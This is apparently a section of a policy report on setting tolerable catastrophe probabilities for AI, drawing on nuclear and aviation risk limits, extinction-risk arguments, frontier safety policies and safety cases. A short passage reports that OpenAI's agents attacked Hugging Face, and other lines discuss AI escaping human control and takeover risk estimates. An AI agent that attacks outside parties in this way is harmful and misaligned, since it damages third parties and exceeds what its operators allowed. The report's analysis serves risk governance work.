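Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) judged risks against two numerical limits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces this scheme to HSE's 1992 document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations. Risks above the upper limit are unacceptable, and risks below the lower limit are broadly acceptable. A risk between the two is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

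For a member of the public, the upper limit is a 10⁻⁴ chance of death a year and the lower limit is 10⁻⁶. The upper limit for workers is 10⁻³. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose it because it was close to the risk of the most dangerous occupations at the time. The public's upper limit was about the yearly risk of dying on British roads when HSE wrote the scheme. Like the American goals, these limits started from existing risks.

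The legal meaning of the duty in the middle dates from a 1949 court case about a coal mine. An operator must reduce a risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 1,000 people live beside a plant and each has a 10⁻⁴ chance per year of being killed by it, so the plant causes 0.1 expected deaths a year. A modification that halves the risk prevents 0.05 deaths a year, which is worth £100,000 if society values preventing a death at £2 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the operator must make the modification if it costs less than £1 million a year.

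The grid fleet's limit allows 0.0001 expected deaths a year. By the same calculation, halving that is worth only £100 a year, or £1,000 with the factor of ten. At such low risks the duty requires almost no spending, which is why HSE could set a lower limit below which it doesn't examine risks closely.

HSE's limits, however, cap the risk to each individual but not the total number of deaths. If ten million people depended on the grid and each bore an annual risk of 10⁻⁴, about 1,000 would die every year. A power station has few close neighbours, so the individual limit keeps its total low. For an AI system that reaches millions of people, a limit on total deaths is usually the one that matters.

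The method spread more widely than the numbers. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that consultation respondents accepted the framework as universally applicable. But HSE had also warned that other industries would not necessarily get the same limits as nuclear power, because people accept some hazards more readily than others. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which now regulates British reactors, still treats tolerability as central to its decisions.

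Operators use the lower limit as evidence that they have reduced risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In its *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a new reactor, EDF Energy compares its calculated risks with the regulator's Basic Safety Objectives, which correspond to the broadly acceptable level. Meeting them supports the case that the risk is ALARP, but the company still has to make that case. A verifier could check the two numerical limits much like any other harm bound. To check ALARP, it would also need a list of alternative designs with the cost and risk of each, which a proof about one policy in one world model does not contain.

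### One in a billion flight hours

The best-known number in aviation is one in a billion per flight hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, traces its origin in the current advisory circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The number came from British regulators who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned as follows:

- A severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
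- Failures in the design of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, so systems should cause fewer than one in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- An airliner has at most about 100 different system failures that could destroy it, so each one may have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The first two steps produced the Concorde standard, which limited the total probability of catastrophic system failures to 10⁻⁷. Adding up every hazard proved "onerous and somewhat impractical", so the British assumed there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share of the limit. The FAA adopted the result in 1982 and has not changed it since.

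Nobody has to count the failures for a particular aircraft. If a modern airliner had 300 potentially catastrophic failures, each at the limit, together they would cause an accident every 3.3 million hours, three times as often as the British intended. The FAA also accepts a calculated value up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. According to its circular, the numbers are not accident-rate goals and are meant for checking one failure at a time, alongside engineering judgement. Even so, the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators plan to apply 10⁻⁹ to small electric aircraft that carry passengers over cities, whose systems and accident history have little in common with Concorde's.

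The circular sorts failures into five severity classes. Failures with no effect on safety have no probability limit. For the other four classes, the limit gets stricter by a factor of 100 with each increase in severity, forming a stepped version of the frequency-consequence curve.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 10⁻³ |
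| Major | much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not anticipated to occur during the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. Suppose that a type has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 9 per cent chance of ever happening in that fleet, which roughly fits the definition. A hundred different possible failures, each with that probability, would cause about nine accidents on average, so the 10⁻⁹ limit fits the definition for each failure separately but not for all of them together.

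Aviation rules don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, except in a few narrow circumstances. The designer has to assume that any one part will break and show that the aircraft survives. Where a catastrophe needs two failures and one of them could go undetected for several flights, a further rule limits the probability of each. In the FAA's example, the undetected fault has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present and the other failure has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁶ per hour, so the product is at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers can check each of these probabilities by measurement and inspection far more easily than they could check the product.

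### What the accident records show

The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. In that time, three accidents have severely damaged the cores of large commercial reactors: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so the rate of severe core damage is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year if we count the three accidents, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ if we count the five reactors.

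That record is consistent with a true accident rate of 10⁻⁴, which would produce two accidents on average and three or more about a third of the time. It is hard to reconcile with 10⁻⁵, the core-damage limit that *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists for France, Russia, Finland and Canada, because the chance of three or more accidents at that rate would be about 1 in 900. The comparison is a little unfair to the stricter limit, because many countries apply it mainly to newer designs and the Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had no Western-style containment building. Containment has also fallen short of the goals set for it. The American advisory committee wanted fewer than one core melt in ten to cause a large release, but two of the three accidents did.

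A single country's record is much less informative. American reactors have run for around 5,000 reactor-years with one such accident. The chance of at least one by now would be about 39 per cent at a true rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and about 5 per cent at 10⁻⁵, so one accident in more than half a century of operation isn't enough to tell which rate is right.

The calculated risks have changed by much larger factors than the record could show. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group critical of the nuclear industry, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, and later revised this to twice as likely. The group also argues that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors has proved much less reliable in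 practice than stated in the risk assessments.

Aviation has a far richer record. Fatal accidents to large airliners are now well below one per million flight hours, and the FAA justifies keeping the old numbers by arguing that safety in service has been acceptable. That safety comes from the whole system of redundancy, inspection, training and accident investigation, and nobody can say how much of it is due to the 10⁻⁹ threshold.

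The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a design can meet the probability limits and still be deadly. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Its safety analysis classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. Regulators allow major failures to happen 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones, and the rule against catastrophic single failures doesn't apply to them. The software could therefore rely on one sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings activated it on two flights, the crews lost control, and 346 people died.

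A more accurate failure rate for the sensor would not have helped, because the mistake was in the severity rating, which depended on a guess about how pilots would respond. The FAA still considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. The analysis may treat the crew's response as successful if the warning is recognisable and the response isn't too demanding. After the crashes, Congress passed a 2020 law on aircraft certification that called for clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. The 2024 circular carries out that instruction and also asks manufacturers to consider what happens if the crew does the wrong thing or nothing.

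A safety specification can contain the same mistake. If the engineers of the grid fleet assume that control-room staff will cancel any bad dispatch order within ten minutes, they might leave bad orders out of the harm event. The verifier would then prove a very low probability of catastrophe without counting the cases where nobody noticed the order. It is safer to define the harm event by its final outcome, people without power, and to include operators who react slowly or not at all in the world model.

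### What an AI specification can borrow

The most useful thing to borrow is the chain from a goal that the public can understand to limits that an engineer can check. The grid fleet's engineers could meet their limit of one catastrophe in a million years by showing that the fleet pushes the grid into a dangerous state at most once in 10,000 years, and that independent protective equipment then fails to contain the trouble at most once in 100 times. The NRC's advisers separated core melt from containment for much the same reason, since neither system had to achieve the whole figure alone. The second probability has to hold in exactly the situations where the fleet has already failed. If the same AI also adjusts the settings of the protective equipment, one error could defeat both, and the multiplication would be invalid. (How to divide a limit among the parts of an AI system is a larger question.)

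Neither regulator treats a number as sufficient. The FAA generally regards a purely quantitative analysis as inadequate to show that a failure is extremely improbable, and the NRC's goals supplement its ordinary rules. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that AI companies use risk thresholds mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A provable specification depends much more on its threshold, since the system runs if the proof succeeds. A rule modeled on the no-single-failure requirement would reduce that dependence by prohibiting any design in which a single copy, sensor or software update could cause a catastrophe, however improbable.

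The derivations are harder to apply to AI. The Concorde calculation started from an accident rate observed over many years of flying, then used the share of accidents due to one cause. AI catastrophes have no comparable record from which to estimate either number. The third step assumed a list of about 100 failures, which engineers could draw up because they knew what each pump and cable was for. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model, and if the list is incomplete, the failures' shares don't add up to the total risk.

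The American health goals also depend on geography. The NRC could choose distances of one mile and ten miles because the dose from a release falls with distance and a reactor holds a limited amount of radioactive material. An airliner crash harms only the people on board and those beneath it. The blackout example keeps this advantage because a grid also covers a limited area. The harm from an AI that helps somebody make a pathogen has no such boundary, so the neighbours whose background risk would set the limit could be everyone.

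The regulators' numbers also leave out deliberate acts. The NRC excluded sabotage from its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and the FAA's definition of external events excludes it too. An AI that chooses its own actions is in some ways more like a pilot or a saboteur than a valve, and the regulators declined to give a number for pilots or saboteurs. Proof could in principle do better, because a verifier can examine an AI's policy directly, while a pilot's mind is not open to mathematical analysis. The world model would still need probabilities, or ranges of them, for the behavior of operators, attackers and everyone else who reacts to the AI.

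## Setting a tolerable probability for AI catastrophe

Regulators mainly choose an acceptable level of risk by looking at the risks people already take, copying another industry's number, or weighing harms against benefits, according to Koessler and colleagues. Most copy another industry's number, which has produced rough agreement on the risk to one person. Many regulators use a limit of a 10⁻⁶ chance of death a year. They have not reached similar agreement on accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable frequency ranges from 10⁻⁶ a year for moving dangerous goods in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ a year for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland.

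AI companies have no closely comparable risk limit to copy, especially for human extinction, the harm that most published arguments about AI catastrophe consider. Those arguments support limits ranging from 10⁻²² a year to a one-off risk of 97 per cent.

### A small share of background risk

The American nuclear safety goals limit the risk a plant adds to 0.1 per cent of the risks its neighbours already face. To apply the same rule to extinction, a specification writer has to decide whether to take 0.1 per cent of one person's risk of dying or of humanity's existing risk of extinction.

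Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of everyone alive. Extinction would kill everyone, so an AI with a yearly extinction probability of *p* adds *p* to each person's yearly risk of death. Under the 0.1 per cent rule, *p* could be as high as 8 × 10⁻⁶ a year. No individual would notice the difference, but the expected number of deaths would be 62,000 a year.

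Humanity's natural risk of extinction is much smaller. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high that risk could be, given how long humans have survived. If the rate is μ a year, the probability of surviving *t* years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten. For the genus *Homo*, which has survived for two million years, a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 gives the same one-in-ten chance.

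The survival record could make a species look safe even if its extinction risk was high, because only survivors can look back at it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, where intelligent observers could arise at any time, accounting for the bias raises the limits by less than a factor of two. They found that it seriously weakens the limits only if observers need a nearly fixed span of time to evolve, almost as long as the whole record, which they think is implausible.

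The table applies the 0.1 per cent rule to several background risks. Its two pandemic rows come from *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which converts forecasts into yearly probabilities that a genetically engineered pandemic wipes out humanity once the technology exists. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The bottom row uses *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which puts the rate of natural planet-destroying events at no more than about one in a billion years.

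| Background risk | Per year | 0.1 per cent of it |
|---|---|---|
| One person's death from any cause | 8 × 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Extinction by engineered pandemic, domain experts | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Natural extinction, record of *Homo sapiens* | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Extinction by engineered pandemic, superforecasters | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Natural extinction, record of the genus *Homo* | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
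| Natural destruction of the planet | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |

The rule that AI risk should not exceed 0.1 per cent of natural background risk has produced limits nearly seven orders of magnitude apart. The estimates of natural risk are also upper bounds, so the true figure may be much lower, and a limit based on them may allow AI far more than 0.1 per cent of the actual risk.

Adding human-made risks to the background creates a perverse incentive, because the allowance for AI then rises as engineered pathogens become more dangerous. A threshold based on the domain experts' forecast would allow about 140 times as much risk from AI as one based on the superforecasters' forecast, though neither forecast is about AI.

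The method works better for ordinary accidents, where there are records to count. Suppose a region had a blackout of the size in the grid fleet's specification about once every 50 years before the fleet arrived. A limit of 0.1 per cent of that rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is 20 times looser than the assumed limit of one in a million.

### Harm that would not have happened anyway

Another approach compares the world with the AI to the world without it. The formula in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) does this with its "DoNothing" baseline. Even with a better baseline for the grid, such as the existing control room, the formula gives no credit for harm the AI prevents, a property that some people will want and others won't.

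Suppose that the control room lets a catastrophic blackout happen once in 50 years. The fleet would prevent nine out of ten of these but cause a new kind of blackout once in 500 years, so the total would fall to one in 250 years. The verifier would reject the fleet even though it makes blackouts five times rarer, because the chance that somebody is newly harmed is still about 1 in 500 a year, 20 times ARIA's limit of 10⁻⁴. A limit on the net change in risk would accept it. The choice between these limits depends on whether an AI may expose some people to a new danger in order to rescue others, a moral question that the formula settles implicitly. The formula also counts a year in which one person dies the same as a year in which everybody does.

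Dalrymple's revised thesis lists regret calculations among the tools a specification may need, but Dalrymple does not work one out. Regret generally means the shortfall from the best available alternative, not from inaction. For the grid, that alternative could be the safest of the control room, the previous software and the new software. A limit on regret would tighten whenever a safer option appeared.

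AI developers and policy researchers usually discuss "marginal risk", the increase in risk that a system causes. Koessler and colleagues think this measure suits dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks. If AI creates a new danger, such as a system that escapes human control, the baseline is zero and the marginal risk is the total risk. They recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

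It is less clear whether the baseline should be the world without AI, the world with the AI systems already on sale, or the world with the systems that competitors are about to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that the last option could lead each company to behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Suppose attackers have a 10⁻⁶ chance per year of causing some catastrophe without AI, and a 10⁻⁴ chance with a sufficiently capable model from any company. Two companies are each about to release such a model. Each reasons that attackers will have the other's model anyway, so its own marginal risk is zero. Both models pass a marginal-risk threshold, and the risk rises a hundredfold. Lawyers recognize the same weakness in the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's action. When two actions are each sufficient to cause the harm,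 neither counts as a cause under the test.

The baseline can also rise even if no company expects a rival to act badly. Suppose a rule lets each new release add up to 10 per cent to the existing risk. If every release adds the full 10 per cent, the risk after 50 releases is 117 times its starting level, even though every company obeyed the rule. With a fixed allowance of 10⁻⁷ per release and a starting risk of 10⁻⁶, it would be six times the starting level. The grid fleet faces the same problem once the last human dispatchers have retired, because each new version is then judged against the one before it.

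Fixing the baseline at the world before any such AI existed stops the drift, provided that all developers share one total allowance. However, this baseline becomes harder to estimate over time. After ten years of AI-assisted hacking, nobody can observe how often attackers would have succeeded without AI.

### Multiplying probability by lives

Arthur Compton, who led one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, is said to have set a limit on the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* collects the conflicting accounts. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck recalled Compton telling her that he would not have proceeded if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. In 1976 Hans Bethe, the project's chief theorist, denied that there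 had ever been such a probability, saying ignition was impossible. Compton never disputed Buck's version, but he died three years after she published it.

The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of human extinction amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. If future people count, the expected loss rises to 30 million lives on a low estimate of 10¹³ future people, and to 3 × 10⁴⁸ on a high estimate of 10⁵⁴.

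Compton set his limit while he believed the alternative might be a Nazi victory. He told Buck that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. His case is therefore awkward for anyone who thinks large benefits justify large extinction risks.

Physicists returned to the problem in 1999, when newspapers reported that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory might destroy the Earth. A CERN report put the risk from one type of dangerous particle at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸ and called this a "safe and stringent upper bound". In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected that this bound, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, allows up to 120 expected deaths over the collider's ten-year run. He argued that nobody would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public, whatever physicists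 might learn from it.

Kent calls a risk of destroying the Earth negligible only if it is far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, the probability at which the expected number of deaths reaches one. Using existing tolerances for radiation hazards, he proposes a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year if only people now alive count, and 10⁻²² if future people count too. For the second limit he assumes only that the population stays at 10 billion until the sun consumes the Earth.

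The method depends on treating a tiny chance of killing everyone as equal to a certainty of killing a few. Its main attraction is consistency, because a safety budget spent on other principles would save fewer people on average. But it can require probabilities so low that no evidence supports them. Collider physicists had unusually good evidence, because cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses this evidence to put an upper bound of 10⁻¹² on the yearly risk from accelerators. That bound is still a thousand times higher than one of Kent's stricter limits and ten billion times higher than another. There is no comparable natural evidence for advanced AI.

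Kent's two limits differ by a factor of ten million, but the figure for future people assumes that nothing else ends humanity first. If 8 billion people live 80 years each, 100 million are born every year. With a constant extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would last another 870,000 years on average, and about 11,000 people would be born for each one alive today. At the 0.023 per cent yearly risk that domain experts assign to engineered pandemics, the average would be 4,400 years, with 55 births for each person alive today.

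The more pessimistic someone is about other dangers, the less weight future people get in their limit on AI risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) makes this point more generally. In its model, both individual mortality and extinction risk give people a reason to discount the future, so admitting that extinction is likely weakens the incentive to prevent it. The conclusion is weaker if the danger is temporary, because a civilisation that survives a risky century and then becomes safe has a very long future to lose.

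### Weighing risk against benefits

Kent's method gives colliders no credit for what they might achieve, which is reasonable for an experiment whose benefit is knowledge. Economists treat AI differently because the potential benefits are so large. Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how long a society should go on using a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In the simple version that he presented to Markus Academy (2023), an online economics seminar, a planner chooses the number of years *T* for which to run the AI and maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the utility of consumption:

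$$\max_T\; e^{-\delta T}\, u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

Here δ is the yearly extinction risk, *g* is the growth rate, *c*₀ is initial consumption, *u* measures how well off people are at a given level of consumption, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction *g* but brings an expected loss of δ*v*, so the planner should stop when δ*v* = *g*. With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year, that happens when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

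The Digital Speaker's *AI*, a short summary of Jones's work, reports that with 10 per cent annual growth and a 1 per cent annual risk, people might accept a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in return for a 50-fold rise in income over 40 years. The numbers can be reproduced by assuming that a year of life is initially worth six years of consumption and that utility grows with the logarithm of consumption. The value of a year of life, *v*, then rises from 6 to 10 years of consumption in 40 years, while consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of survival falls to e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent.

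The result depends heavily on how quickly extra income stops improving people's lives. Under a common alternative assumption, in which utility levels off towards a maximum, the planner stops after about four and a half years with consumption up by 57 per cent, having accepted a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly extinction risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner never starts under either assumption, because δ*v* is already greater than *g*. According to Bostrom's summary of Jones's work, the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. Extra life does not lose its value as people get richer.

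Bostrom's simplest model counts only that benefit, while later versions add a better quality of life. In the simplest one, he assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's yearly death rate, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy whenever

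$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

that is, whenever *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give 33 per cent. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who considers risky surgery because the disease will be fatal anyway.

The 97 per cent figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. Bostrom also models a choice of launch dates, in which safety research gradually reduces the risk while people keep dying of ordinary causes. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and slow progress makes waiting less worthwhile. In his basic model, the best date moves later if people value future years less than present ones, for example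 by 3 per cent a year.

The calculations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* count only people who exist now. The forum version warns that finding the best timing overall would require considering other important factors, and that it does not analyse the question from the perspective of future generations. A reply in the forum discussion argues that governments use an even narrower basis, since voters give little weight to people born in future millennia and not much to foreigners. That may be true of governments, but it is not a good reason for a specification to copy them.

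### Limits that AI researchers have named

Researchers often publish estimates of the risk from AI but rarely say what risk they would accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky considers disaster roughly certain with current techniques. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the total risk of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent. The median answer in a survey of AI researchers was 5 to 10 per cent, while two self-described optimists put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1 per cent. Even the optimists' forecast is more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

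The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is an exception. He wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2 per cent if, in return, humanity learned the answers to its greatest questions. At today's population, 2 per cent is 160 million expected deaths, whereas Kent refused to accept even 120 in exchange for knowledge. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches a similar figure from a different starting point, finding that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. It also finds that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take larger risks, which is a reason to worry about who gets to make the decision.

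Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose no tolerable percentage for now. They want an open-ended worldwide ban on advanced AI development, though they appear to favour building superintelligence eventually. Dalrymple's 10⁻⁴ is the closest to a published limit for a provable specification, but he uses it to illustrate a formula. As of April 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists open problems in both setting risk criteria and deciding which risks to accept.

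### Delay and consent

People who favour accepting more risk argue that a strict limit would also lead to deaths, by delaying a superintelligence that could prevent them. A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as occur from all causes in 16 months. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those ordinary deaths, each year of delay would lead to 62 million deaths and would need to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it would prevent only a tenth of them, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough.

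Delay can also increase the risk of extinction from other causes. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that superintelligence could reduce most other dangers, so postponing it lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the rest. Based on the pandemic forecasts, a ten-year delay would add about 0.23 percentage points of extinction risk using the domain experts' figures and 0.0016 using the superforecasters'. For someone who wants above all to prevent extinction, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces AI risk by at least a quarter of a point. Someone who counts only the lives of people now alive, and expects AI to save nearly all of them, would need a reduction of about eight points.

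The usual reply to Bostrom's heart surgery analogy is that the patient consents to the risk, whereas a company that launches superintelligence would expose eight billion people who have not. Those people would also disagree about how long to wait. By Bostrom's figures, a healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in any year, and so a 0.7 per cent chance of dying during a ten-year delay and missing the benefits. An elderly person with a 10 per cent yearly chance of dying has a 65 per cent chance of missing them. The model uses an average life expectancy, which hides this conflict between young and old.

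Consent also has a long history in risk regulation. Starr's factor of 1,000 between chosen and imposed risks is unreliable, but dividing by it would reduce the 33 to 97 per cent risk that a willing patient might accept to between 0.03 and 0.1 per cent for an unwilling one. During the Manhattan Project, the public couldn't consent to the risk because it didn't know about it. Kent wanted risk limits to be agreed well before anyone proposed an experiment, with help from experts who had no stake in it.

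Defenders of an early launch can answer that nobody consents to delay either, including cancer patients who die during a moratorium. No policy can have everyone's agreement, but the two options are not quite equal, because a government that delays can reverse its decision later, and most legal systems treat people who impose a new danger more harshly than people who fail to provide a cure. Those who expect to die during the delay may find neither point persuasive.

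### Twenty-one orders of magnitude

The limits use different units, so the table shows each one as the risk of extinction accepted over ten years. Yearly limits are multiplied by ten, and one-off risks are counted in full.

| Argument | Extinction risk accepted over ten years |
|---|---|
| Kent, counting future people | 10⁻²¹ |
| Kent, counting people now alive | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.1 per cent of natural extinction risk (genus *Homo*) | 10⁻⁸ |
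| Compton, for one bomb test | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The common individual limit of 10⁻⁶ a year | 10⁻⁵ |
| Aaronson | up to 0.02 |
| Jones, at 1 per cent a year | 0.1 |
| Bostrom, now or never | 0.97 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 21 orders of magnitude. Seven come from whether future people count, and the other fourteen come from whether the lives AI might save can offset the lives it might end. Kent multiplies the risk by the whole population and counts no offsetting benefit. In Bostrom's comparison, everyone who bears the risk also shares the benefit, so population size cancels out. This accounts for about nine of the fourteen orders of magnitude, which is the gap between Kent's second row and the individual limit. The remaining five come from the very large benefit Bostrom assumes.

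Only an AI that might plausibly save billions of lives could justify those fourteen orders of magnitude. The grid fleet couldn't, because the existing control room already keeps the power on and the fleet's main benefit is cheaper electricity. Koessler and colleagues describe a more modest method, from shipping regulators, that suits this kind of benefit. The regulators used aviation's revenues and safety record to work out how much economic benefit should accompany each expected death, then applied that ratio to ships. If the ratio were one death per $2 billion of revenue and the fleet earned $200 million a year, the fleet could cause 0.1 expected deaths a year, or one 100-death blackout every 1,000 years. That is a thousand times looser than the assumed limit. The method would also be wrong for any system whose benefits, like those of basic science, don't appear in anyone's revenue.

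## Who sets the number: developers, regulators and the people affected

Published figures for tolerable extinction risk differ by 21 orders of magnitude, so the literature doesn't settle which threshold a specification writer should use, and someone has to choose. Public regulators chose the thresholds for reactors and airliners. As of late 2026, the companies that build the most advanced AI models mostly set their own thresholds, and most of these are not probabilities.

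### Limits on what a model can do

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. One example is the ability to give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers publish these thresholds in frontier safety policies, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as protocols for keeping the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023 and later counted twelve such policies.

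At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or the safeguards in place. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that developers most often use capabilities, because a company can test what its model does much more easily than it can estimate how many people the model will harm. The harm also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society defends itself. A threshold based on capabilities alone may therefore be too loose or too strict, and it reveals little about harms that test scores don't capture, such as violations of fundamental rights.

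These thresholds affect what companies do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached "Critical", the top cyber capability level in its own policy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The number in the new rules is a deadline rather than a probability of harm. Staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

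In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure even less directly tied to harm. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better), and not to cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives log-scale scores for OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Scores from different companies may not be comparable, and they may not reflect abilities that a model gains later in training.

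International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal did not specify the monitoring milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Eight days later, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company's leaders said the first limit should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. Reliable monitoring may be a sensible condition for continuing, but a score of 0.76 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of catastrophe.

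### Acceptance criteria in the European code

The European Union asks for a decision about acceptable risk. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes one way to meet them. The chairs who led the drafting call the code a voluntary tool in a statement on the website *AI Act Documents*.

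Under the code's Commitment 4, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, providers specify their own criteria for accepting systemic risk, judge whether the model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead with developing, selling or using it. The commitment contains no probability, and providers choose how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must still define measurable risk tiers in advance, in terms of model capabilities.

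Fixing the criteria in advance stops a company from deciding, after a worrying test result, that the result was acceptable. It doesn't require companies to set the same criteria, so two providers could both comply while tolerating risks that differ by a factor of a million. The code covers models but not the systems that other companies build with them, so the operator of the grid fleet would have no duties under the code unless it also provided the underlying model.

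### Safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

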